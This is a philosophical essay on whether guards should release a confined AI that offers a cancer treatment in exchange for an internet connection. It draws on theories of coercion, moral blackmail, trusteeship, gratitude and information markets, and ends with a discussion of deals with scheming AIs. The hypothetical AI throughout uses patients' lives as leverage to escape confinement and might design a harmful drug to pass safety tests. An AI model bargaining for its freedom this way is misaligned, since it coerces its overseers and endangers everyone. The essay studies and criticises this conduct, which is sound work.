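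White's account can also cover help that nobody is obliged to give. In an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a millionaire offers to pay for an operation that a poor woman's child urgently needs, but only if she sleeps with him. Feinberg thought this offer coercive because she has no acceptable alternative. White suggests that, even if the millionaire has no duty to pay, he should not let a child's operation depend on whether he gets sex. The mother should not have to see herself as answerable for the lost operation if she refuses. An AI that lets patients' lives depend on whether it gets a connection acts much as the guards do.

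However, the relation between the demand and what the AI is withholding matters. White compares two people who know about an affair. One says he will tell the deceived spouse unless he gets money, and the other says he will tell unless the unfaithful partner confesses. Only the first has clearly stopped considering whether telling the spouse is right. An AI that asks for laboratory data because it cannot finish the treatment without them is more like the second person, and may not be making a threat at all. Nozick distinguished threats from warnings by whether the speaker chose the bad consequence to influence the hearer, and an AI that truthfully says it lacks the data has not chosen that consequence.

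White's account applies only if the AI has responsibilities that it can shift onto the guards. If the AI is only a mechanism, the guards cannot complain that it has done so.

Some theorists doubt that "coercion" has a single meaning. Kiener gives the example of someone who threatens to break your window unless you kill a person. The threat wrongs you, which may be enough to make it coercion, but it would not excuse the killing, because a window matters far less than a life. Mitchell Berman concluded from such differences that we need separate concepts for wrongful interference, reduced blame and invalid consent. Others think the same conditions apply in each case but that some cases require more pressure. On either view, the AI's demand might wrong the guards without excusing them for releasing it, so even finding the right baseline would not tell them whether to comply.

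### What the guards may do

If the AI is making a threat, the guards can complain about how it has treated them, but the patients still need the treatment just as much. The guards may therefore give in if the demand is small enough. Even Gewirth thought that we should meet a fairly unimportant demand to save hostages. If meeting the demand would put everyone else at serious risk, the guards may refuse, and they must refuse if complying would do more harm than the AI threatens.

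If the AI is exploiting the patients' need, the guards should ask who stands to lose if they accept its terms. A drowning man may promise his life savings to a greedy rescuer because the money is his to give. Guards who open the connection risk other people's safety, which is a reason to press for better terms, or to refuse if there are none.

If the AI is a person and its confinement is wrong, the guards should release it whether or not it explains the treatment. If it is a person but is dangerous, they may keep it confined, as they would someone in quarantine. They should then judge its claim to freedom on its merits and on the danger it poses, and should not count the offer of a cure for or against releasing it.

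The guards are least free when the AI makes a plain offer, though they may seem most free then. They cannot refuse on a whim if the AI asks for something trivial, such as a game of chess, and they cannot accept just because nobody has threatened them. Nozick contrasted an addict's regular supplier with a stranger who offers the addict drugs for beating somebody up. The stranger is making a genuine offer, but the addict must still refuse it because the victim is not a party to the deal. If the AI asks for a connection that adds a 1% chance of extinction, everyone in the world is in the victim's position, so the guards must refuse even if the AI has broken no promise, made nobody ill and asked politely.

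## How the guard's duty comes to look like a wrong

A guard who keeps the connection shut is doing what he agreed to do. Before the AI made its offer, nobody could have blamed him for this. Now the same conduct seems to let about 3 million people die, on the earlier estimate for a single common cancer. Philosophers call this kind of pressure moral blackmail.

The philosopher Simon Keller's *Moral Blackmail and the Family* (2016) defines moral blackmail as a wrongful strategy for forcing a person to act by manipulating her circumstances so that doing anything else would be morally wrong. Colburn's short book *Moral Blackmail* (2025) gives a similar definition and treats moral blackmail as a kind of forced action that ethics has neglected.

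In one of Keller's cases, retold in Lai's *Sit-ins, Blockades, and Lock-ons* (2024), a man wants to go on holiday without his dog, and his neighbour refuses to look after it. He leaves it on her doorstep anyway, knowing that she thinks it wrong to let a dog die, and she has to take it in. In another case, an official who wants to cut teachers' pay announces the cut just before the exams. The teachers' best way to resist would be to strike, but he knows they won't abandon their students at such a time.

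Keller writes mainly about the family, where he thinks moral blackmail helps keep women and girls doing most of the caring. He argues that governments also use it when they leave families with caring duties that the state would otherwise carry out.

From these definitions and cases we can draw four conditions.

1. The blackmailer wants the target to do something that she was free not to do.
2. He changes her circumstances in order to make her do it.
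3. After the change, everything else she could do really is morally wrong.
4. He acts wrongly in making the change.

The guards usually meet condition 1 easily, since before the offer they were free to keep the AI confined, and even obliged to. They do not meet it if they had no right to confine the AI. Lai discusses climate protesters in Queensland who locked themselves to a railway to stop coal trains. He assumes that the mining company already had a duty to stop exporting coal, so the protesters only gave it another reason to do its duty, which is not blackmail. By the same reasoning, an AI that demands the freedom its guards already owe it does not blackmail them. But Lai adds that protesters may endanger only themselves. They could not kidnap strangers and tie them to the track, no matter how harmful the coal was. An AI that bargains with patients' lives is uncomfortably close to those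 kidnappers, though it did not make anyone ill.

That difference raises a doubt about condition 2. The dog's owner creates the emergency on the doorstep, whereas the patients had cancer before the AI spoke. *Moral Coercion* (Bazargan 2014) describes a closer case, in which a bomb-maker has carelessly lost a bomb in a crowded place. A villain knows where it is, and will tell her only if she first kills his enemy. He didn't put the bomb there, yet Bazargan counts this as moral coercion, his name for much the same tactic, because the villain deliberately prevents her from avoiding both harms. The AI does the same to the guards by withholding the treatment. It would not be doing so if it told them about a treatment they could then use.

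An AI with no purposes can't meet condition 2, because it does nothing in order to make anyone act. Colburn seems to use "moral blackmail" more loosely. He applies it to people today who leave climate change for later generations to deal with, though few of them are trying to force their descendants to do anything. In his sense, guards might face moral blackmail even from an AI with no purposes, or perhaps from the people who built it.

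Condition 3 matters most. If releasing the AI adds a 1% chance of killing everyone, complying would kill far more people on average than refusing, so refusing is not wrong and the AI has only attempted moral blackmail. The attempt may still succeed, because a guard can believe he has no decent alternative when he has one. If release adds only a one in a million chance, the expected deaths from complying fall to 8,200, and the AI may really have left the guard no acceptable choice but to comply.

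### Coercion, manipulation and honest persuasion

Bazargan points out that moral blackmail is harder to escape than robbery because it relies on harm to someone other than the person being coerced. A bank clerk may defy an armed robber because the life she risks is her own. A guard who finds the reasons for complying decisive has no such freedom, because holding out would be wrong. The two kinds of coercion can also overlap. Bazargan imagines a kidnapper who threatens to kill a woman's child unless she robs a bank. She may have a moral duty to save the child, but she will act out of love rather than duty, and he thinks there is no sharp line between moral and ordinary coercion here.

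Emotional manipulation affects how a person makes decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists guilt trips as an example, along with emotional blackmail, such as threatening to sulk or withdraw friendship. It also quotes Joseph Raz's view that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation perverts the way that person reaches decisions. Keller calls moral blackmail manipulation, but the blackmailer manipulates the target's circumstances. The guard may be calm, well informed and thinking clearly, and still see that patients will die if he refuses. If he were upset, a night's sleep might free him from a guilt trip, but it would not change the facts about the treatment.

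An AI that makes a conditional offer does more than persuade the guard. If it only argued honestly that confinement delays many cures, it would be drawing his attention to reasons that exist whether or not it mentions them. By withholding a treatment until he opens the connection, it creates a reason for opening it, which it could remove by explaining the treatment. The reason is still a good one because people really will die, and a guard who dismisses their deaths as a trick has misunderstood his situation.

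This is why moral blackmail works best on conscientious people. A neighbour who didn't care about dogs could have left the animal on the step. Lai observes that the blackmailer profits from his victims' decency, which gives others an incentive to try the same thing. But Bazargan notes that a threat to make things worse has little effect on someone who believes that certain acts are forbidden whatever the consequences. A guard who believed this about opening the connection would refuse at once, but he would also refuse if the risk were one in a trillion.

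### How the AI can wrong a guard by making him do right

Suppose the risk really is so small that the guard's only permissible choice is to open the connection. If he opens it, he acts rightly. We don't normally complain when someone gets us to do the right thing, and a friend who talks a man out of robbing a shop has done him a favour. It is therefore unclear what the guard can complain of.

Keller accepts that moral blackmail can seem paradoxical but insists that the idea is coherent and describes something familiar. His definition suggests a solution, because it places the wrong in what the blackmailer does to the target's circumstances. The dog's owner wrongs his neighbour by leaving the dog, which takes away a choice that was hers. She is right to feed it, but that doesn't undo what he did. The would-be robber has no such complaint against his friend, because he was never free to rob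 the shop.

Chokvasin (2025), in *Moral Blackmail*, a review of the book, explains that Colburn worried that morality itself might seem to blackmail us, since every moral demand rules out the alternatives. Colburn replies that a person who does what morality requires acts willingly, for reasons she accepts on reflection, while a blackmailed person is not really willing, even though she may think she is deciding for herself.

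Colburn once held a view that left less room for this kind of force. *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn, 2008) considers a strong swimmer who jumps into a pond to save a baby because nothing else would be morally acceptable. If that made the act non-voluntary, the swimmer would not be responsible for the rescue, which seems absurd. Colburn concluded that only the prospect of serious harm to ourselves makes our choices non-voluntary. On that view, a guard who opened the connection purely to save strangers would do so voluntarily. In the later book, Colburn holds that another person can force us by making the alternatives morally unacceptable, though he still denies that moral demands alone can force us.

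He also distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. Explanatory responsibility concerns a person's part in causing something, and evaluative responsibility concerns what follows for him, such as blame. A guard who opens the connection under moral blackmail helps cause whatever the AI does next, but it may be wrong to blame him for it. Chokvasin objects that a person may learn he was blackmailed and still willingly take full responsibility for his choice.

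The appeal to unwillingness has a further weakness. A guard who has always cared about cancer patients might open the connection gladly, without any hidden reluctance, and the AI would still have used him. Bazargan's account explains this better because it doesn't depend on how the guard feels. Bazargan thinks moral coercion wrongs its target in three ways.

Moral coercion uses people's own aims against them. The guard wants to protect people, and the AI can use this to get him to expose everyone to a danger. If he cared less, the AI would have had no reason to tie the treatment to the connection. Moral coercion is also unfair, because the coercer relies on the target to follow moral rules that the coercer is breaking. And it leaves the target morally permitted to do only what the coercer wants. Bazargan quotes Terrance McConnell, who had earlier compared the target to a puppet.

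Bazargan says that using people's aims in this way does not always wrong them. He imagines a racist who could easily save someone from a flood but thinks she ought to let him die because of his race. Another person gets her to save him by threatening to spend a lifetime on charity for people of that race. The racist has no complaint, because she already had a duty to save him. Likewise, guards who had a duty to free the AI before it offered them anything would have no complaint about being made to free it, although the patients might.

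These answers all concern a guard who is right to comply. Whether he is right depends on what has happened to his duty to keep the AI confined, which can be understood in three ways.

### If the patients' need overrides the duty to confine

The lives at stake may outweigh the duty, so that refusing is simply wrong. This is the most natural view if release adds only a one-in-a-million risk. A night watchman who has promised not to leave the gate should still leave it to pull a child out of the canal, and if he stays, his promise doesn't excuse him.

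Some writers would give less weight to lives that somebody is using as leverage. *On the Morality of Killing Human Shields* (2026) argues that when an enemy uses human shields, an army may discount their presence to some degree when planning the operations the shields were meant to deter. The paper rejects the argument that the enemy alone would be responsible for the shields' deaths. It defends the discount by appeal to rule utilitarianism, the view that acts should be judged by the rules that would have the best results if people followed them. If guards counted each patient as half a life, the break-even risk for a single cancer would fall from 0.037% to about 0.018%. But an argument about rules for warfare is hard to extend to a guard who may meet only one such AI, and the patients could fairly ask why the AI's conduct should make their lives count for less.

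Bazargan gives the guard a little more freedom in close cases. He thinks we have a prerogative to resist being used, which may permit us to refuse even when complying would have slightly better results. At an added risk of 0.036%, complying would be expected to kill about 2.95 million people and save 3 million, so a guard might claim this prerogative. But it probably could not justify an expected net loss of nearly 50,000 lives, since the guard would be protecting only his own independence.

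A decent guard who has refused wrongly should admit it and, if the AI's offer is still open, accept it. A guard who rightly complies may also owe compensation to people harmed as a result. Bazargan holds that someone we harm as the lesser evil has done nothing to lose her rights, so she may be due compensation even though we had to harm her. If the released AI ruined a town, the townspeople should first seek redress from the AI, which is most responsible. If they could get nothing from it, they might have a claim on the guard. He couldn't reply that being blackmailed made him less responsible. In Bazargan's example, a bystander must throw a bomb towards one person to save thirty children. Bazargan thinks she is equally responsible whether a villain threw the bomb at the children, expecting her to do this, or it was left over from a war and rolled off a roof by chance.

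Suppose the guard's own daughter has the cancer. On this view she is already counted among the 3 million, so her illness does not change the calculation. Her father ought to comply for her sake only if he ought to do so for strangers. Parents may spend their own savings on their child while other children go without, but the guard would be risking everyone else's safety, which does not belong to him.

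A guard whose daughter needs the cure may have a better excuse than his colleagues if he wrongly opens the connection. Colburn (2008) counted harm to people whose well-being we take as our own as harm to ourselves, so a father who opened the connection only because he couldn't face losing his daughter would not be acting voluntarily. If he also acted out of duty to the other patients, Colburn would call his act voluntary, because fear for her was no longer his only reason. The less selfish father oddly has the weaker excuse, though he may also have less need of one.

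### If both duties remain

Even if refusing is right, the guard's duty to the patients may not disappear. Bernard Williams argued in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) that a conflict between duties is more like a conflict between desires than one between beliefs. If two of my beliefs can't both be true, I have a reason to give one up, but if I can't do two things I ought to do, the one I leave undone may continue to trouble me, and I'm not confused if it does. His example was Agamemnon, who sacrificed his daughter so that the Greek fleet could sail to Troy. Someone may lie awake after such a choice even if he is convinced that he acted for the best.

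Ruth Barcan Marcus defended a similar view in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980). She argued that a moral code can be consistent even if it could require us to do two incompatible things, which many philosophers had denied. She described a card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The rules conflict when a red king meets a black two, but they are consistent because, with a lucky shuffle, the players could finish a game without a conflict. In the same way, duties to confine a dangerous AI and to save the sick are consistent, because in most circumstances people can fulfil both. Marcus thought that guilt could be appropriate after a dilemma whichever duty we had fulfilled, and that this guilt gives us a reason to arrange our lives and institutions so that we face fewer dilemmas.

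A guard who accepts this will not tell the patients' families that he had no duty to them. He will explain what he did and why, support the search for the treatment elsewhere, and try to make sure nobody faces the same choice again. He should also expect to feel worse than an onlooker would. In a later essay, Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would try to console him, but think less of him if he felt only what any spectator felt.

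However, the guard may never have had a duty to the patients. If saving them would have meant risking billions of lives, Singer's principle never required him to do it, so he did not fail in any duty to them. He can be sorry that they died, as he might be sorry about deaths in an earthquake, but guilt would be a mistake. I think this objection succeeds for most of the patients, who are strangers with only a general claim to his help.

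That argument is much less convincing when one of the patients is the guard's daughter. A father's duty to his child doesn't depend on a general principle about rescue, and taking a job as a guard doesn't end it. He may be right to refuse, but he has still failed to do something she could reasonably expect of him. He owes her the truth about what he turned down, and as much of his time as she wants. If he felt no guilt at all, we would wonder what sort of father he was, even if we agreed with his decision.

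### If the duty is not the guard's to trade

Refusing may also look wrong only because we imagine that the guard is free to set aside his duty in exchange for some benefit. Suppose a trustee looks after an orphan's inheritance, and a hospital could use the money to save fifty lives. It would be good of the orphan to give the money away when she grows up, but the trustee can't do that for her. The patients have no complaint against him for refusing, since the money was never his.

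On this view, the guard owes his duty to everyone the AI might harm, and each person can give up only their own claim to protection. Even if every cancer patient in the world begged him to open the connection, he would still owe that duty to everyone else.

Unlike most trustees, the guard was not appointed by the people he protects. He still has a duty to them, just as a zookeeper has a duty to the zoo's neighbours to keep the tigers in, even if they have never heard of him. It would be wrong for the zookeeper to let a tiger out in exchange for a cure.

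A trustee is also an attractive target. Keller (2018), in *Fiduciary Duties and Moral Blackmail*, writes that fiduciaries, people with a legal or professional duty to act for someone else's benefit, can come to share a special moral relationship with the person they serve, with obligations beyond the original job. An outsider can sometimes control how those obligations grow. The AI might ask a guard to read it one patient's letters every morning, supposedly to refine the treatment. After a month he might owe her more than he owes a stranger, and the AI would have chosen both the patient and when to make its demand.

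Trustees sometimes ought to exceed their authority, which weakens this view. If the orphan owned a boat and someone were drowning beside it, the trustee should use it to save them. A guard who let 3 million people die to avoid a one in a billion risk, or about eight expected deaths, could hardly plead that the decision wasn't his. So his lack of authority doesn't rule out every release. But it does give him a reason to refuse when the danger is serious or in dispute, and to take the offer to people with a better claim to decide for everyone.

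Afterwards the guard, like any trustee, must tell the people he serves what the AI offered, what he thought the danger was and why he refused. He need not apologise for the deaths, though they should sadden him. Hiding the offer would be a serious failure, because it would stop anyone from correcting any mistake he made.

If the guard's daughter is ill, he has a conflict of interest, and an ordinary trustee in that position would step aside. He could then plead for her like any other parent, and someone else would decide. If nobody can replace him in time, he must refuse the cure whenever he would refuse it for a stranger's child. That is the right way to treat his connection to her in the decision, but it covers only his duty as a guard. He is still her father, and his lack of authority to accept the cure does not reduce what he owes her for refusing it.

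## Accepting a discovery without granting the demand

A guard who loses the treatment because he keeps the connection shut has had to choose between the patients and everyone else, but guards don't always face that choice. The AI is trying to trade information, which is hard to sell because letting a buyer examine it usually means giving it away.

### Why information is hard to sell

The economist Kenneth Arrow described this difficulty in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth to him until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". Unlike a car taken for a test drive, a formula can't be returned once someone has read it. Patents let inventors show an invention and still charge for its use, but a confined AI has no patent and can't sue anyone.

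A confined AI that offers a treatment in exchange for a network connection is in a weaker bargaining position than it seems. If it explains the treatment to prove that it works, the guards have the treatment and can keep the connection shut. If it explains nothing, they have only its word. In the cancer case the guards don't doubt that the treatment works, so something other than an explanation must have convinced them, most likely a record of success. Guards will believe an AI about its tenth treatment if the first nine worked. An AI may therefore have to give away many treatments before it can bargain with one.

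The AI may also unintentionally reveal clues about the drug. Guards can ask what any buyer would ask, such as whether the drug is a pill, how cold a hospital must keep it and which patients should avoid it. Each answer helps chemists narrow their search.

Competition further weakens the AI's bargaining position. Explaining a treatment takes almost no effort, so if two AIs know the same one and both want something for it, each gains by asking for slightly less than the other, unless they cooperate. The guards could also restart the same AI from a saved copy and present the problem as routine chemistry, with no hint that lives depend on it. If the AI is a person, though, this is uncomfortably like questioning a prisoner repeatedly and erasing his memory after each session.

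### Instalments and proof without disclosure

The AI could recover its leverage by explaining the treatment in instalments. Suppose the drug takes ten steps to make, and chemists need six months to work out each step they lack. Before the AI explains anything, they are five years from the drug. If it would cure all cancers, that delay means 30 million deaths. Once they have nine steps, they are six months away, and learning the last step from the AI would save 3 million lives. The greatest added risk of extinction that could justify granting the AI's demand in return for that step is 0.037%, down from 0.37% for the whole treatment.

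A shrewd AI would therefore explain the hardest step last. If the chemists would need five years to work out that step alone, the AI loses nothing by explaining the other nine first, and doing so shows them that it knows chemistry.

The AI could also ask for something small in return for each step, such as a set of recent journals for the first and the use of a laboratory robot for the second. No single concession amounts to release, but all ten together might, so the guards should judge each request along with everything they have already granted. Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who don't trust each other can often trade in small steps, because whoever cheats loses the trades still to come. That works badly when the last concession is an internet connection, because the guards may have nothing left to withhold once the AI has it.

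The AI's other option is to prove that it has the treatment without revealing it. In 1535 the Italian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia solved thirty problems set by a rival, which convinced people that he could solve cubic equations, while keeping his method secret. Cryptographers have since invented a general technique, the zero-knowledge proof, that lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

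In a standard example, someone claims to know how to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. She shuffles the three colours, covers every country, and lets a doubter uncover two neighbours at random. He sees two different colours but learns nothing about the rest of the map, because she shuffled the colours first. Then she shuffles again and he picks another pair. If the map has 1,000 borders and she is bluffing, at least one border has the same colour on both sides, so he has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching her each round. After 10,000 rounds, her chance of escaping is at most about 1 in 22,000.

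Mathematicians can translate the claim "I have a proof of this theorem, no longer than so many pages" into a colouring problem of this kind. So in principle, an AI could convince its guards that it had proved a theorem and still demand something in return for the proof. It can't do the same with a drug, because the claim that a molecule cures people can't be written as a formula. It would need something more like Tartaglia's contest, where an outside laboratory might make the drug from sealed instructions, test it and tell the guards only the result.

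Guards who agreed to such a test would strengthen the AI's bargaining position, because they would then believe in a treatment they didn't have. But if they refused every test, they might turn down a real cure without knowing it. They could instead agree to a test on condition that the laboratory publishes the formula if the drug works. An AI that wanted to help patients would have little reason to object to that condition.

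### Whether a free gift creates a debt

If the AI hands over the treatment without conditions and a week later asks for an internet connection in return, the guards may feel that they owe it something, even though they never agreed to a trade.

Nozick thought people could not create debts in this way. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he wrote that you may not give someone a book and then take his money for it, even if he has nothing better to spend the money on. He also imagined a neighbourhood that sets up a public address system, on which each adult spends one day a year playing records and telling stories. In his view, a man who has enjoyed listening for months need not give up a day when his turn comes.

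Nozick was attacking the principle of fair play, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had set out in 1955. Roughly, it holds that when people restrict their own freedom for a joint enterprise, those who benefit from it should do their share. A. John Simmons defended part of the principle in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) by distinguishing benefits that people accept from those they merely receive. People in the street merely receive music from a loudspeaker, since it reaches them all. But a man who refuses to help his neighbours dig a well, and then secretly draws water from it at night, has accepted a benefit and owes them something.

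The guards are more like the man at the well, because nobody can thrust a cancer drug on them. They have to pass on the formula, and somebody has to build a factory. So Nozick's book example doesn't by itself show that they owe nothing. But the man at the well owes only a share of the digging. The guards and the AI have no joint enterprise with burdens to divide, and exposing 8.2 billion people to danger couldn't be anyone's fair share of such burdens. The patients, who benefit most, haven't agreed to anything.

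Gratitude is a better description of what the guards might owe. Fred Berger argued in *Gratitude* (1975) that we are grateful for another's goodwill, and not just for the benefit. If the AI gave the treatment only so that the guards would owe it something, it showed them little goodwill. If it did so sincerely, they should thank it and listen carefully to what it asks. A man whose life a prisoner has saved might speak for him at a parole hearing, but he shouldn't let him escape.

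People often feel obliged when they owe very little. Dennis Regan tested this in *Effects of a Favor and Liking on Compliance* (1971). He asked male students at Stanford to rate paintings alongside a second student, who was secretly working for him. During a break, the second student left and came back either with two bottles of Coke, one for the participant, or with nothing. A third group got their drinks from the experimenter. The second student later asked each participant to buy raffle tickets at 25 cents each. In The Copywriter Club's *P2 2-3 Reciprocity*, a retelling for advertising copywriters, the tickets were to pay for a school gym and the prize was a Corvette.

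Students who had received a Coke from him bought about 1.7 tickets on average, compared with 0.9 for those who had received nothing. A drink that cost about ten cents brought in about 20 cents in extra sales. Before the break, Regan had let the participants overhear the man being either pleasant or rude on the telephone. The Coke increased his sales even when he had been rude, so a guard who dislikes or distrusts an AI may still feel indebted to it.

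People might return a favour only because the giver will notice if they don't. In *The Effect of a Favor on Public and Private Compliance*, Whatley, Webster and colleagues (1999) designed an experiment to separate this motive from a sense of obligation. They did a small favour for some of 166 undergraduates, then made a request of all of them. Jerry Burger and colleagues reported in 2009 that people return favours even when nobody will find out. An earlier experiment by Burger found that a favour made people more likely to agree to a request five minutes later, but not a week later.

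These experiments involved soft drinks and small requests. A guard who could release a dangerous AI would surely think harder than a student buying a raffle ticket, but he would also have received far more than a Coke. Waiting a week before discussing a request that follows a gift would hardly inconvenience the guards, and might remove much of the pressure.

### The Irish health service and the free key

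In May 2021, a criminal gang gave away a decryption key it had been trying to sell to Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services. The gang had used a program called Conti to encrypt the HSE's files in the early hours of 14 May. According to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned, the HSE switched off all its computer systems to contain the attack, and many doctors and nurses went back to pen and paper. The HSE and the government announced the same day that they would not pay a ransom.

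The gang was selling both a key to unlock the files and its silence about the patient data it had stolen. On 20 May it posted a link to a working key for free, but it still demanded money, reportedly $20 million, for not publishing the data. The HSE took the key and continued to refuse to pay. The same day, it obtained a High Court order against anyone sharing the stolen data.

Before the HSE used the key, the firm investigating the attack tested it and confirmed on 21 May that it worked. By 24 May staff had a procedure for using it securely. They had unlocked about 47% of the servers by 14 June, but unlocking the rest took until 21 September. PwC thought it highly likely that recovery would have taken considerably longer without the key. Some data might also have been lost for good, because the HSE copied its backups to offline tape only from time to time.

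The HSE was right to use the key without paying, and right to spend a day testing it even though hospitals badly needed their records. But its choice was easier than the guards' would be. The files already belonged to the HSE, so the gang was only returning what it had no right to withhold, whereas cancer patients have never had the AI's treatment. Testing a drug also takes years rather than a day. And the HSE had cut off the gang's access before the key arrived, whereas a gift from a confined AI might itself let the AI out.

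The case also does not show that people who refuse firmly can expect a gift. The gang may have had other reasons for giving up the key, such as fear of the police, and it kept the stolen data to bargain with. An AI could likewise give away one cure and demand something in return for the next.

### Discoveries from unreleased models

AI companies already publish discoveries made by models that the public can't use, so people can have a discovery without access to the system that made it. These models are hardly confined, however, and the companies report no demands from them.

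The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the claim that all the points where the zeta function equals zero that matter for the distribution of prime numbers lie on a single line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of its model Claude made progress on this related question in August, raising the figure to 67.2%.

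A staff member who was not a mathematician had asked Claude to try to prove the hypothesis itself. Its first 650 ideas failed. He told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, while he mostly sent messages of encouragement. Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human expert check it. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians checked it, and the company also published a version that a computer could check. Anthropic didn't expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the whole hypothesis.

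On 20 November, one of those two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge, announced a proof of the whole hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he posted it on his own website and didn't name the version of Claude. According to Mills, it was an unreleased research version. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* reports that Alpöge had first asked Amodei whether he was free to announce the result, because Anthropic was about to sell its shares to the public.

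OpenAI has published even more results in this way. In August, Quartz (2026) reported that the company's then-unreleased model Astra had solved ten problems, each open for at least ten years. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal system's solution to a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In October, the company published 722 manuscripts from another unreleased model, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, then the company's strongest paid service.

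Reserving future models for internal use would make this arrangement permanent. Mills says outsiders might then get access only through products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics. But keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, an Anthropic spokesperson told her, since it can still do harm inside the company.

### Why a proof is easier to accept than a drug

Alpöge published his proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The proof has 17 million lines, far too many for anyone to read. Yet within a day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct.

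The communities checked four things. The hypothesis had to be stated correctly in Lean, and Mathlib already contained a statement that experts had vetted. The code had to compile, which dozens of people confirmed on their own machines. The code also had to prove the Mathlib statement and not an easier one that resembled it, so two independent tools compared the statement it proved with the one in Mathlib. Finally, each step had to follow from the ones before, and several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the whole argument. Two of these programs come with a proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided the usual foundations of mathematics are sound.

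A hostile author could hide instructions to attack the computer checking the code somewhere in its 17 million lines, so the communities ran the final checks on an inert copy containing only the logical steps.

Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check using the files and instructions in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). One checker took under four minutes and another about 28. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so a Claude model helped to check a proof that a Claude model had helped to find. That would be a reasonable worry if his were the only check, but it matters little because dozens of people have compiled the same code and produced the same file.

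So nobody needs to trust Claude, or even Alpöge, to accept that the hypothesis is true. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that he didn't yet understand the proof, but that the computer was "way pickier than I am".

Proofs are harder to check without Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October collection had a version a computer could check. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. It had warned that some results without a Lean version might have problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

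If we don't assume that the AI's treatment is genuine, a drug is harder to check than a proof. Everything needed to check a proof is in the file, but a drug's safety depends on what it does in millions of people over many years. A trial can detect only the harms that appear in its participants while doctors are monitoring them. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular injury, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, by the usual statistical standard. Among 10 million patients, that would be 10,000 injuries. A ten-year trial would also miss any harm that first appears after fifteen years.

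Hidden dangers in drugs normally arise by accident, and doctors know roughly where to look for them. A hostile AI that knew how people test drugs could design a dangerous one to pass those tests.

| Discovery | How people can check it | What the check might miss |
|---|---|---|
| A proof written in Lean | Run independent checkers, in minutes or days | A formal statement that doesn't mean what people think |
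| A new use for an old drug | Run trials, and consult decades of safety records | Harms peculiar to the new patients |
| A new molecule | Run laboratory tests and then years of trials | Rare or late harms |
| A modified virus that attacks tumours | Run the same tests, with longer monitoring | Changes in the virus as it multiplies |
| A program that hospitals must run | Read the code and test it on an isolated machine | Hidden functions |

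If guards could choose what to ask for, the first two rows would be a good place to start. A new use for an old drug might save as many patients as a new molecule, and the AI would have played no part in designing the drug.

A correct discovery can also be dangerous. Anthropic says Claude has found an attack that seriously weakens HAWK, a scheme for signing digital documents. Other people can check that such an attack works, but that doesn't justify publishing it before someone fixes the weakness.

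### If taking freely ends the giving

If guards use whatever the AI reveals but never grant its demands, it may stop revealing anything. Arrow saw the same problem in markets. Once a discovery exists, society does best to let everyone use it free, because one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. But if inventors expect this, they have less reason to invent. Patents are a compromise between free use and the incentive to invent, and guards might need a similar compromise with the AI.

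How much the guards stand to lose depends on why the AI helps. It will keep helping if it wants to help patients, or if its builders trained it to answer questions. An AI that helps only because it hopes to be released will stop when it loses hope, but the guards could have kept its help only by releasing it or by letting it go on hoping for a release they would never grant. The objection is strongest when the AI would accept some other reward, such as time to work on problems of its own choosing or money for a cause it favours, because granting a few such rewards would be a small sacrifice for a series of cures.

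### Promises to a confined AI

Guards might instead promise the AI an internet connection, take the treatment and break their promise. But the AI in the cancer case demands the connection first, probably because it can't enforce a promise, so the guards would have to build a convincing imitation of the internet and let the AI believe it was free.

The guards should not have made this promise if keeping it would endanger everyone. If the AI can be wronged, they wronged it by deceiving it about what it most wanted. Many people would forgive the lie, since police officers lie to kidnappers, and an AI that withholds a treatment while patients die has little right to complain. Once the guards had made the promise, they would not be wrong to break it, because giving their word cannot create a duty to endanger everyone.

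Tartaglia's dispute with another mathematician, Girolamo Cardano, is an example of such an argument. In 1539 Tartaglia told Cardano his method for solving cubic equations, after Cardano swore to keep it secret. Cardano later learned that someone else had solved them first, decided that this released him from his oath, and published the method in 1545, crediting both Tartaglia and the earlier solver. Mathematics gained a great deal, but Tartaglia thought Cardano had robbed him and denounced him for years.

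The practical case against lying to the AI is stronger than the moral one. In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris proposed that developers pay AIs with bad aims to reveal those aims or do useful work, while the AIs are still too weak to seize power. Such deals work only if the AI believes it will be paid. It has good reason to doubt this, because developers often deceive models to test them, and later models may learn from published accounts how people treated earlier ones. If a lie wins a treatment that would save 3 million lives but loses the guards an even chance of getting three more like it, the lie does more harm than good.

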